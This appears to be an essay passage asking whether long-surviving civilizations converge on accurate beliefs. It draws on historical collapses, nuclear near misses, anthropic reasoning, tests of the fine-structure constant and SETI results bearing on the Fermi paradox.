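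Some evidence suggests that populations, as opposed to states, get tougher. In 2024 Philip Riris and his colleagues compared archaeological records from 16 regions over 30,000 years. Populations that had suffered more frequent declines were better at withstanding later ones and recovered from them faster. They may have learned from experience, for instance by storing more food, but the records are evidence only of population size, not of what people knew.

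None of these studies measured how accurate a society's beliefs were, so none tested premise 3 directly. Individual cases support different conclusions. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. They ate nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha also ate, but did not know how to prepare it properly, and it probably made them ill. The one survivor of their party lived because the Yandruwandha fed him. Survival depended on practical knowledge, although the Yandruwandha did not know the chemistry behind it.

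In the conquest of the Americas, disease mattered more than knowledge. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, a year before the city fell, and epidemics helped reduce the population of the continent by perhaps 90 per cent over the next century. The Spanish understood smallpox no better than the Aztecs did, but many were immune because they had caught it as children. Their ships and steel did reflect better practical knowledge, but the Maya had long used a zero, while many Spanish accountants still used Roman numerals. In 1562 the friar Diego de Landa burned dozens of Maya books, and only four are known today.

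The history of the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, is harder to reconcile with the view that good values protect a society. The Moriori had a law against killing, which seems to have served them well for centuries on islands with no neighbours and too little room for a long feud. When armed Māori arrived in 1835, the Moriori met and decided to keep their law rather than fight. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest. Similarly, in Starling and Forgan's model, colonists without restraint could overtake peaceful ones.

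### Near misses

Conquest and collapse have always been local. Since the mid-twentieth century, humanity has also faced a developmental crisis that could affect everyone, and it has so far avoided a nuclear war between nuclear-armed states.

Humanity has come close to nuclear disaster several times. In January 1961 an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and both bombs fell. One went through most of the steps to detonation, and an engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single switch had prevented it from exploding. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, talked him out of it. Witnesses disagree about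 how close the captain came to firing.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. It had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He later said he had been only about half sure.

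A 2014 report from Chatham House, a research institute in London, counted 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 on which someone nearly used a nuclear weapon. If each had a 10 per cent chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding war in all 13 was $0.9^{13}$, or about 25 per cent. So our survival would not be very surprising even if the danger had been severe. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais argues that we survived more through prudence than luck, because in most of these cases the safeguards worked and leaders behaved cautiously. The 10 per cent is a guess, and a false alarm that an officer is trained to question may have carried much less risk. But prudence does not explain as easily why Arkhipov was on that submarine rather than another.

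### What our survival shows

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, so two hostile powers have been able to fight a nuclear war for about 77 years. If the risk was 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long was about 46 per cent. If it was 0.1 per cent, the chance was about 93 per cent. This period is too short to teach us much about the risk, since avoiding war for that long only about doubles the odds of the lower figure relative to the higher one.

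An observation selection effect may make the record weaker still. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that we are bound to underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented our existence. They called this the anthropic shadow. In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens with probability $P$, and if it does, observers like us still exist afterwards with probability $Q$. Among the worlds that have observers, the proportion with a catastrophe in their past is

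$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

If $P$ is one half and $Q$ is one tenth, this is about 9 per cent. Half of all worlds suffer the catastrophe, but only one in eleven of the observers finds a record of it, and the rest may think their world is safer than it is.

Critics accept the arithmetic but doubt that it should change our estimate of the risk. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survivorship does not create the bias many people suppose. Suppose, for example, that a thousand people play Russian roulette, half with empty guns and half with one bullet in six chambers, and each pulls the trigger ten times, spinning the cylinder before each pull. All 500 people with empty guns survive, as do about 81 of those with loaded guns. None of the survivors could have observed their own death, yet 86 per cent of them have empty guns, so each is right to think theirs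 is probably empty.

The disagreement is about whether we may count our own existence as evidence. Suppose we want to know whether $P$ is 0.5 or 0.1, and we find no catastrophe in our past. If our existence counts, the probability of this finding is $1-P$, which favours the lower risk by 1.8 to 1. If we take our existence for granted, we must divide $1-P$ by the probability that we exist, and with $Q$ at one tenth the ratio falls to 1.09 to 1. If $Q$ is zero, the ratio is 1 to 1, and we can't learn anything about $P$ from the record.

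Thomas's side seems to have the stronger argument for a population of civilizations like the gamblers. The shadow is also weaker for nuclear war than for a giant asteroid, because a nuclear war would probably have left some people alive to remember it. Near misses leave witnesses too, so we can study them without much distortion.

Our survival may be good evidence that the risk of nuclear catastrophe was low, but it is not good evidence that we were wise. The risk could have been low because leaders understood deterrence, because they were afraid, or because nuclear bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce. Only the first explanation has much to do with true beliefs. The last is a fact about physics that would have protected a foolish species just as well.

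### Complexity and ethics

The futurist John Smart is more hopeful about how long survival changes a civilization. In an essay for the website Centauri Dreams, he argues that ethics and empathy hold societies together, and that both grow as a society's networks become more complex. He expects this to happen on other planets too, and to continue when machines succeed biological life. If he is right, old civilizations would converge on goodness through a similar course of development, much as embryos of one species grow into similar adults. He admits there is little science today to prove or disprove this.

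Some of the evidence supports Smart. Historians' estimates suggest that the murder rate in England fell from around 20 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about 1 in the twentieth century. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial peoples and found that those with money and trade between communities told more tales about trust, helping others and moral rules that apply to everyone. He offers tentative evidence that trade was part of the cause. Trade connects unrelated people, so this is close to what Smart predicts, though people may praise honesty to strangers in their stories more often than they practise it.

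War fits his claim less well. Smart cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in 2011 that violence had declined over history. But very large wars are rare and irregular, so a long peace can occur by chance. In 2018 Aaron Clauset calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically reliable change.

Complexity has also brought new cruelties. In 2016 Joseph Watts and his colleagues examined 93 traditional cultures of the Pacific and South-East Asia. They found human sacrifice in 25 per cent of the egalitarian cultures and 67 per cent of the most stratified, and their analysis suggested that the practice helped elites stay in power. The Atlantic slave trade, which carried about 12 million Africans across the ocean, depended on banks, insurers and shipyards that no simple society could have provided. The seven cooperative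 rules are found among hunter-gatherers as well as in kingdoms, so complexity did not create them, though it may have extended them to more people.

One of Smart's readers suggested that he was mistaking survivorship bias for development, because embryos with serious defects die early and leave only the healthy ones to grow up. Smart replied that both happen, but his intuition was that the adult's own complexity did more to make it stable. The same question arises for societies, and the records of states give him little support, since their risk of ending did not fall with age. The reader also pointed to the fall of Rome, after which western Europe took more than a thousand years to recover. Smart answered that a particular set of organisations had fallen but the wider network had lost little. This is partly true, since scholars in Constantinople and Baghdad preserved much ancient learning.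 But if we can always redescribe a collapse as a loss to some organisation and not to the network, it is hard to see what could count against his claim.

Smart wrote his essay after the death of the Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev, who had sent messages to nearby stars without consulting many people. Zaitsev believed that anyone able to receive them would be more ethical than we are. But the people who reached the Aztecs and the Moriori in better ships mostly applied their rules about loyalty, property and fair dealing to one another.

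## Astronomical observation

In 2008 Alexander Zaitsev helped send a message towards the star Gliese 581, about 20 light years away. It will arrive in about 2029, so no reply could reach us before about 2049. Until another civilization contacts us, we can't compare its beliefs with our own. But astronomers can already test two assumptions behind the convergence argument: that distant parts of the universe follow the same physical laws as Earth, and that old civilizations exist.

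### A number that should be the same everywhere

Most tests of physical law across space and time look for changes in the fine-structure constant, $\alpha$, which is about 1/137 and measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. It helps determine how tightly atoms hold their electrons, so a large change would alter all of chemistry. It also has no units, so aliens with different units of length and time would measure the same value as we do, as long as the same laws apply to them.

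Atomic clocks can reveal whether $\alpha$ is changing now. An ytterbium ion absorbs light at two frequencies that depend on $\alpha$ very differently, so their ratio would drift if $\alpha$ did. *Optical Ion Clock with Engineered Immunity to Motion-Induced Frequency Shifts* (2026) combines new measurements of this ratio with earlier ones and gives a drift of 2.4 parts in $10^{19}$ a year, with an uncertainty of 2.7, consistent with no drift. Even a drift four times as fast would have changed $\alpha$ by only about one part in 75 million since the Big Bang. But $\alpha$ could have changed early on and then stopped changing, so physicists also need evidence from the past.

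Some of that evidence comes from Oklo, in Gabon, where groundwater and rich uranium ore formed a natural nuclear reactor about two billion years ago. The reactor produced samarium-149, which absorbs neutrons with an energy of about 0.1 electronvolts far more readily than others. This energy is what remains when two much larger effects in the nucleus, electrical repulsion and the strong nuclear force, almost cancel. A tiny change in either would therefore have moved it a long way. Uzan (2024), in *Fundamental constants*, reviews calculations that put the shift, in electronvolts, at

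$$\Delta E \approx -1{,}100{,}000 \times \frac{\Delta\alpha}{\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ had been larger by one part in ten million, the energy would have moved by 0.11 electronvolts, more than its present value. The samarium left in the ore is consistent with almost no shift, and Uzan concludes that $\alpha$ has changed by less than about one part in 100 million since the reactor ran.

He also warns against relying too heavily on this limit. In several analyses, the samarium fits equally well with a second solution in which $\alpha$ has changed by nearly one part in ten million. Gadolinium from the same ore counts against the second solution but does not rule it out. The result also depends on how hot the reactor was, and estimates for its different zones range from about 100 to 380 degrees Celsius.

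### The quasar dispute

Light from quasars, the extremely bright centres of some distant galaxies, preserves a record of $\alpha$ from much longer ago. When a cloud of gas lies in front of a quasar, atoms in the cloud absorb some of the light and leave dark lines in its spectrum. The expansion of the universe stretches every wavelength by the same factor, but a change in $\alpha$ would move some lines more than others. After correcting for the expansion, the frequency of a line is roughly

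$$\omega = \omega_0 + q\left[\left(\frac{\alpha}{\alpha_0}\right)^2 - 1\right]$$

where $\omega_0$ is its frequency in a laboratory on Earth, $\alpha_0$ is today's value of the constant, and $q$ differs from line to line. Because $q$ is small for magnesium and much larger for iron, astronomers can use the magnesium lines as a reference and look for a shift in the iron lines. They need very accurate instruments, since a change of ten parts per million moves a line by at most about a third of a pixel.

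In 1999 John Webb and his colleagues reported data from the Keck telescope in Hawaii suggesting that $\alpha$ had been several parts per million smaller billions of years ago. Later data from the Very Large Telescope in Chile suggested that it had been larger. The two telescopes mostly see different halves of the sky, so in 2011 Webb's group proposed that $\alpha$ increases in one direction and decreases in the opposite one. They calculated that the pattern was very unlikely to be due to chance.

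But a small error specific to each telescope could produce the same pattern. Astronomers checked both instruments against the known spectrum of sunlight, using light reflected from asteroids, and found that both distorted the wavelengths. Uzan compares the 293 archival measurements behind the claim with about 30 made specifically to measure $\alpha$. The archival measurements give a change of −2.2 ± 0.9 parts per million, and the dedicated ones give −0.2 ± 0.6.

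Muller, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A sub-ppm upper limit on the cosmological variations of the fine structure*, avoided these instruments by using radio telescopes. They observed water and another molecule, CH, in two galaxies that each lie in front of a quasar. We see these galaxies as they were when the universe was about half its present age. If $\alpha$ had been different then, the two molecules would seem to move at different speeds. In the better of the two cases, their apparent speeds differed by 48 metres per second, with an uncertainty of 28, so $\alpha$ cannot have differed by more than about 0.55 parts per million. Both quasars lie within about 40 degrees of the axis that Webb's group proposed. At that angle, the variation Webb's group reported should have changed $\alpha$ by at least 6 parts per million, more than ten times the limit.

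Bronnikov, Ivashchuk and Khruschov (2025), in *The fine structure constant*, are more open to the possibility that $\alpha$ has really changed. They note that Webb's group still defends its result, and that one analysis of the helium and deuterium left over from the first minutes after the Big Bang favours an $\alpha$ between 1.4 and 2.6 per cent lower than today's. They acknowledge that an unusual number of neutrino types could also explain those amounts.

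The cosmic microwave background is the radiation released about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, when the universe had cooled enough for electrons and nuclei to form atoms. A larger $\alpha$ would have bound the electrons more tightly, so atoms would have formed earlier and left a different pattern of hot and cold spots. *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025) gives a value 0.43 per cent higher than today's, with an uncertainty of 0.17. A gap this large should occur by chance about once in 80 tries. Cosmologists have used the same data to look for many other departures from the standard theory, so they should expect a few results like this, and the paper treats this one as a fluctuation. Data from the Planck satellite alone give a value only 0.05 per cent above today's.

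### Why shared laws are not enough

Civilizations would converge on practical knowledge only if the laws of nature were at least roughly the same wherever they lived. If chemistry varied greatly from one galaxy to another, a species could learn everything it needed to survive at home and still hold beliefs that would be fatal elsewhere. There would still be one truth about the whole universe, including how the laws varied, but no civilization's survival would depend on knowing it.

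The disputed results are far too small to cause this problem. If $\alpha$ varied by ten parts per million, the energy that binds the electron in a hydrogen atom would vary by 20 parts per million, because it is proportional to $\alpha^2$. That would be a great discovery in physics, but it would make no difference to how anyone builds a radio or stops a plague. The possible change of 2 per cent is much larger, but it concerns the first minutes of the universe, long before any civilization existed.

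However, uniform laws don't guarantee convergence. A species about to destroy itself lives with the same $\alpha$ as one that will last a billion years, so a shared constant can't explain why surviving civilizations would agree with each other more than extinct ones did. The same laws may also hold everywhere without every civilization discovering them or describing them in compatible terms, a distinction Daniel Whiteson draws. Nor do quasar spectra provide evidence about moral questions, such as whether cruelty is wrong.

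### Older planets and older neighbours

In 2001 the astronomer Charles Lineweaver estimated the ages of Earth-like planets from the history of star formation and the build-up of the heavy elements that rocky planets need. He concluded that about three quarters of these planets are older than Earth, and that the average Earth-like planet is 1.8 billion years older, give or take 0.9 billion. In 2004 he and two colleagues studied the part of our galaxy that seemed most suitable for complex life and found that three quarters of the stars there were older than the sun.

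Balbi and Ćirković use the later work to give suitable planets an average age of 5.5 billion years, with a standard deviation of 2 billion, and suppose that a technological species takes about 4 billion years to evolve, give or take 1 billion. If every such planet eventually produced one, about a quarter would not have produced theirs yet. Of those that had, only about one in 5,000 would have done so within the past million years. Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, puts the median habitable planet about 2 billion years ahead of Earth. The exact figure hardly matters, because even a head start of one million years is about 200 times as long as recorded history.

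We are also more likely to notice technology that lasts. If a technosignature appeared $t$ years ago and stayed detectable for $\tau$ years, someone at a distance $R$ can detect it today only if

$$t - \tau \leq \frac{R}{c} \leq t$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. In other words, its light must have had time to arrive but must not have finished passing us. Light crosses the Galaxy in about 100,000 years, so anything in the Galaxy that stopped being detectable much longer ago than that is lost to us.

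Balbi and Ćirković simulated a million technosignatures within 1,000 light years of Earth. They assumed that a technosignature was as likely to last between 1 and 10 years as between 10 and 100, and so on up to a billion. On that assumption, only one in nine lasts more than 100 million years. But the chance that a technosignature is visible now is proportional to how long it lasts, so the long-lived ones make up about 90 per cent of those we could detect. Only about one in 70,000 detectable technosignatures would have appeared in the past thousand years.

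If we ever detect another civilization and it is still alive, it will probably be one of the old survivors that the convergence argument is about. But a beacon that has been running for 100 million years might have been built by a species that destroyed itself soon after switching it on.

### What the searches have covered

A civilization that used most of a galaxy's starlight would have to release that energy as heat, which infrared telescopes could detect. In 2015 Roger Griffith and his colleagues reported a search for this heat in about 100,000 galaxies that NASA's WISE satellite had observed. They found no galaxy in which a civilization was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. According to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), only a few were consistent with the use of more than 50 per cent.

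These limits allow for an enormous amount of activity. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. A civilization that used a million times as much would use only about a twenty-millionth of the sun's output. The survey would not have detected such civilizations even if every star in a galaxy had one.

Searches for Dyson spheres look for the same kind of heat around single stars. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilization might surround its star with structures to collect most of its light. In 2024 Matías Suazo and his colleagues reported examining about five million stars and finding seven, all red dwarfs, that gave off more infrared than they could easily explain.

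Tongtian Ren and his colleagues soon found radio sources close to three of the seven candidates. They suggested that dusty galaxies far behind the stars were producing both the radio waves and the extra heat. In 2025 they published a sharper image of one of the radio sources, which turned out to be a galaxy with an active black hole at its centre. A few such chance alignments are likely among five million stars. The other four candidates have no known radio source beside them, but fainter galaxies could be producing their extra heat too.

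Radio astronomers have not detected another civilization. In 2025 Chenoa Tremblay and her colleagues described a search that runs on the Very Large Array in New Mexico while the telescope surveys the sky for other purposes. By September 2024 the search had collected data from more than 950,000 pointings. The team tested its methods on 511 stars and found no sign of technology.

In January 2026 the University of California, Berkeley, announced the results of SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to analyse recordings from the Arecibo telescope for 21 years. The computers picked out about 12 billion signals, which researchers reduced to about 100 that seemed worth checking. The researchers had begun observing the parts of the sky those signals came from again, using the FAST telescope in China, and had not reported a detection.

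Astronomers have examined only a tiny part of what they could search, because a signal might come from any direction, at any frequency and at any time. In 2018 Jason Wright and his colleagues compared the fraction searched by then to a hot tub's share of the water in the Earth's oceans. Distance also limits the search, since the Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that a civilization like ours could detect our ordinary radio leakage from about 60 light years away, and a deliberate message like the one Arecibo sent in 1974 from between 100 and 4,800 light years away.

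### Why best guesses mislead

The silence seems puzzling mainly because people expect many civilizations, often because they put a best guess for each factor into the Drake equation. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this method creates the Fermi paradox.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the problem with nine factors that multiply together to give the chance that a civilization arises at any one star. All we know is that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each, the product is one in a billion. We would then expect 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and an empty galaxy would be a complete mystery because the chance of having none would be less than one in $10^{43}$.

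But the guesses could be wrong. If all nine factors were 0.2, we would expect about 51,000 civilizations, and if all nine were 0.05, only 0.2. When Sandberg and colleagues drew the factors at random many times, the galaxy was empty in 21 per cent of cases. The average was still 100 civilizations, but most of that came from a minority of draws with very high numbers. In half of the draws, the expected number was below about nine. Someone who looked only at the average would therefore greatly underestimate the chance of an empty galaxy.

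"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" first combines other scientists' published estimates for each factor in the Drake equation, which gives a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. It then uses its authors' own judgement of how uncertain each factor is. This gives a mean of 27 million detectable civilizations in the Galaxy, but a median of 0.32. The chance that we are alone is then 52 per cent for the Galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe.

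These figures depend mostly on how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues' middle estimate is that it begins about once on each suitable planet, but they treated an error of 50 powers of ten in either direction as quite normal. This implies roughly a one in three chance that life begins on fewer than one suitable planet in $10^{20}$. Lane is much more confident that life starts easily, partly because it appeared early on Earth. But its early appearance may be an observation selection effect, since intelligence may have had time to evolve only where life started early. The 50 powers of ten are also a judgement, and a narrower range would give a lower chance that we are alone. The more general warning about averages does not depend on that choice.

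Sandberg and colleagues then worked out how much the silence should change these probabilities.

| Observation | Chance that we are alone in the Galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in the survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
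| Nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Radio searches make little difference because they have covered so few stars. The last row has by far the largest effect, but it assumes that civilizations would settle the Galaxy and stay. If most remain at home, the absence of settlers is much weaker evidence that other civilizations don't exist.

The calculation also bears on whether civilizations are short-lived. Depending on the observation, the silence reduced the median estimate of the fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and $10^{37}$, but it reduced the median estimate of a civilization's lifetime by at most a factor of about two. We were already far less certain about how life begins than about how long civilizations last, so an empty sky mostly lowers our estimate of how often life begins. This would change if biologists reduced the uncertainty about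 the earlier steps to less than about seven powers of ten. For now, the silence gives little support to the convergence argument's necessary claim that most species destroy themselves.

In a survey that the philosopher Peter Vickers and his colleagues published in 2025, 58 per cent of astrobiologists agreed that intelligent aliens probably exist somewhere in the universe, and about 10 per cent disagreed. About 87 per cent agreed that at least simple life probably exists, and scientists in other fields gave a similar answer. The survey had 521 responses from astrobiologists and 534 from other scientists.

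Someone could agree with this majority and also with Sandberg and colleagues. The universe may be far larger than the part we can observe, and if it is infinite, even a very unlikely event will happen somewhere. But the survey was about whether intelligent aliens exist, whereas premise 4 also requires enough of them to survive for a long time.

### Four explanations for the silence

Astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations, which is evidence against a universe where many civilizations survive and are easy to detect. (In the grabby aliens model, this problem doesn't arise because such civilizations expand too fast for us to see them before they arrive.) The lack of detections is much less useful for choosing between the following explanations.

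| Explanation | What we should see | What it would mean for the convergence argument |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else arises | Nothing | No other survivors exist to agree with |
| Many arise and nearly all perish | Nothing, or a few ruins | The survivors may have been right, well controlled or lucky |
| Many survive and stay quiet | Nothing, or faint traces nearby | The survivors share quiet habits and perhaps little else |
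| Few arise, and some of those survive | Nothing, because they are too far away | The survivors may agree, but there are few to compare |

The first would be true if some early step, such as the origin of life, were hard enough. Telescopes that can analyse the air of distant planets could test part of this. If they found signs of life on many planets, the origin of life could not be the obstacle, though a later step towards intelligence still might be.

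The second explanation can account for the silence on its own only if the filter removes so many civilizations that almost none are left to converge. Sandberg and colleagues point out that even if 99 per cent of civilizations destroyed themselves, this would do little to explain the silence. Lane uses an estimate that sun-like stars in the Galaxy could have produced about 2.8 million civilizations. If about 1.3 per cent of them survived, as in the earlier illustration with three crises, roughly 35,000 would remain, nearly all of them aligned with reality, and we would still have to explain why we hear from none of them.

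Lane doubts that any such filter exists. He thinks that war, disease or environmental ruin could kill many people and wreck an economy, but would rarely kill every intelligent member of a species. An artificial superintelligence might do so, but it would then take its makers' place, so there would not necessarily be fewer signals to detect. Lane may underestimate how long a species could take to recover from a collapse, or overestimate its chances of building radio telescopes again. Still, if he is right that extinction is rare, the earlier objection that civilizations can collapse and recover counts more strongly against premise 3.

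Surviving civilizations may be quiet because they grow too slowly to fill a galaxy, as the sustainability solution proposes, or because they are hiding, as Lane expects. Lane also defends the much more controversial possibility that some are active on Earth. A slow-growing civilization and a secretive one would be equally hard to detect, even if one was peaceful and the other was planning to destroy its neighbours.

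Distance alone would hide a small number of surviving civilizations. If ten were scattered at random across the Galaxy's disc, the nearest one to us would typically be about 14,000 light years away. Even under the most favourable estimate, an Arecibo-style message sent from there would be too faint for us to detect. If we did hear from them and asked a question, the answer would take about 28,000 years to arrive.

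Suppose we considered the four explanations equally likely before anyone had searched. Suppose also that the chance of finding nothing by now was 100 per cent if nobody else arises, 95 per cent if nearly all perish, and 90 per cent under each of the other two. After the searches, their probabilities would be about 27, 25, 24 and 24 per cent. The starting figures are invented, but the result would be similar for any set in which silence was likely under all four explanations.

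Even if we knew that nearly all civilizations perish, the silence could not confirm that the filter selects for truth. Two galaxies might each have produced a million civilizations, of which 100 survive. In one galaxy, the survivors understood the dangers they faced, while in the other they happened to live on planets where mistakes were rarely fatal. If both sets of survivors are equally quiet, a radio telescope is just as likely to detect nothing from one galaxy as from the other, so silence gives us no reason to favour either explanation.

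Evidence from extinct civilizations might be more useful. In 2016 Adam Stevens and his colleagues considered what astronomers might see if a civilization destroyed itself. A nuclear war could fill a planet's air with dust, and an engineered plague could briefly add gases from decaying bodies. Finding several such planets would be good evidence for premise 2, the claim that technological species face crises of their own making. But astronomers could not tell what the inhabitants had believed. Some might have understood nuclear war as well as we do but had worse luck with a false alarm.
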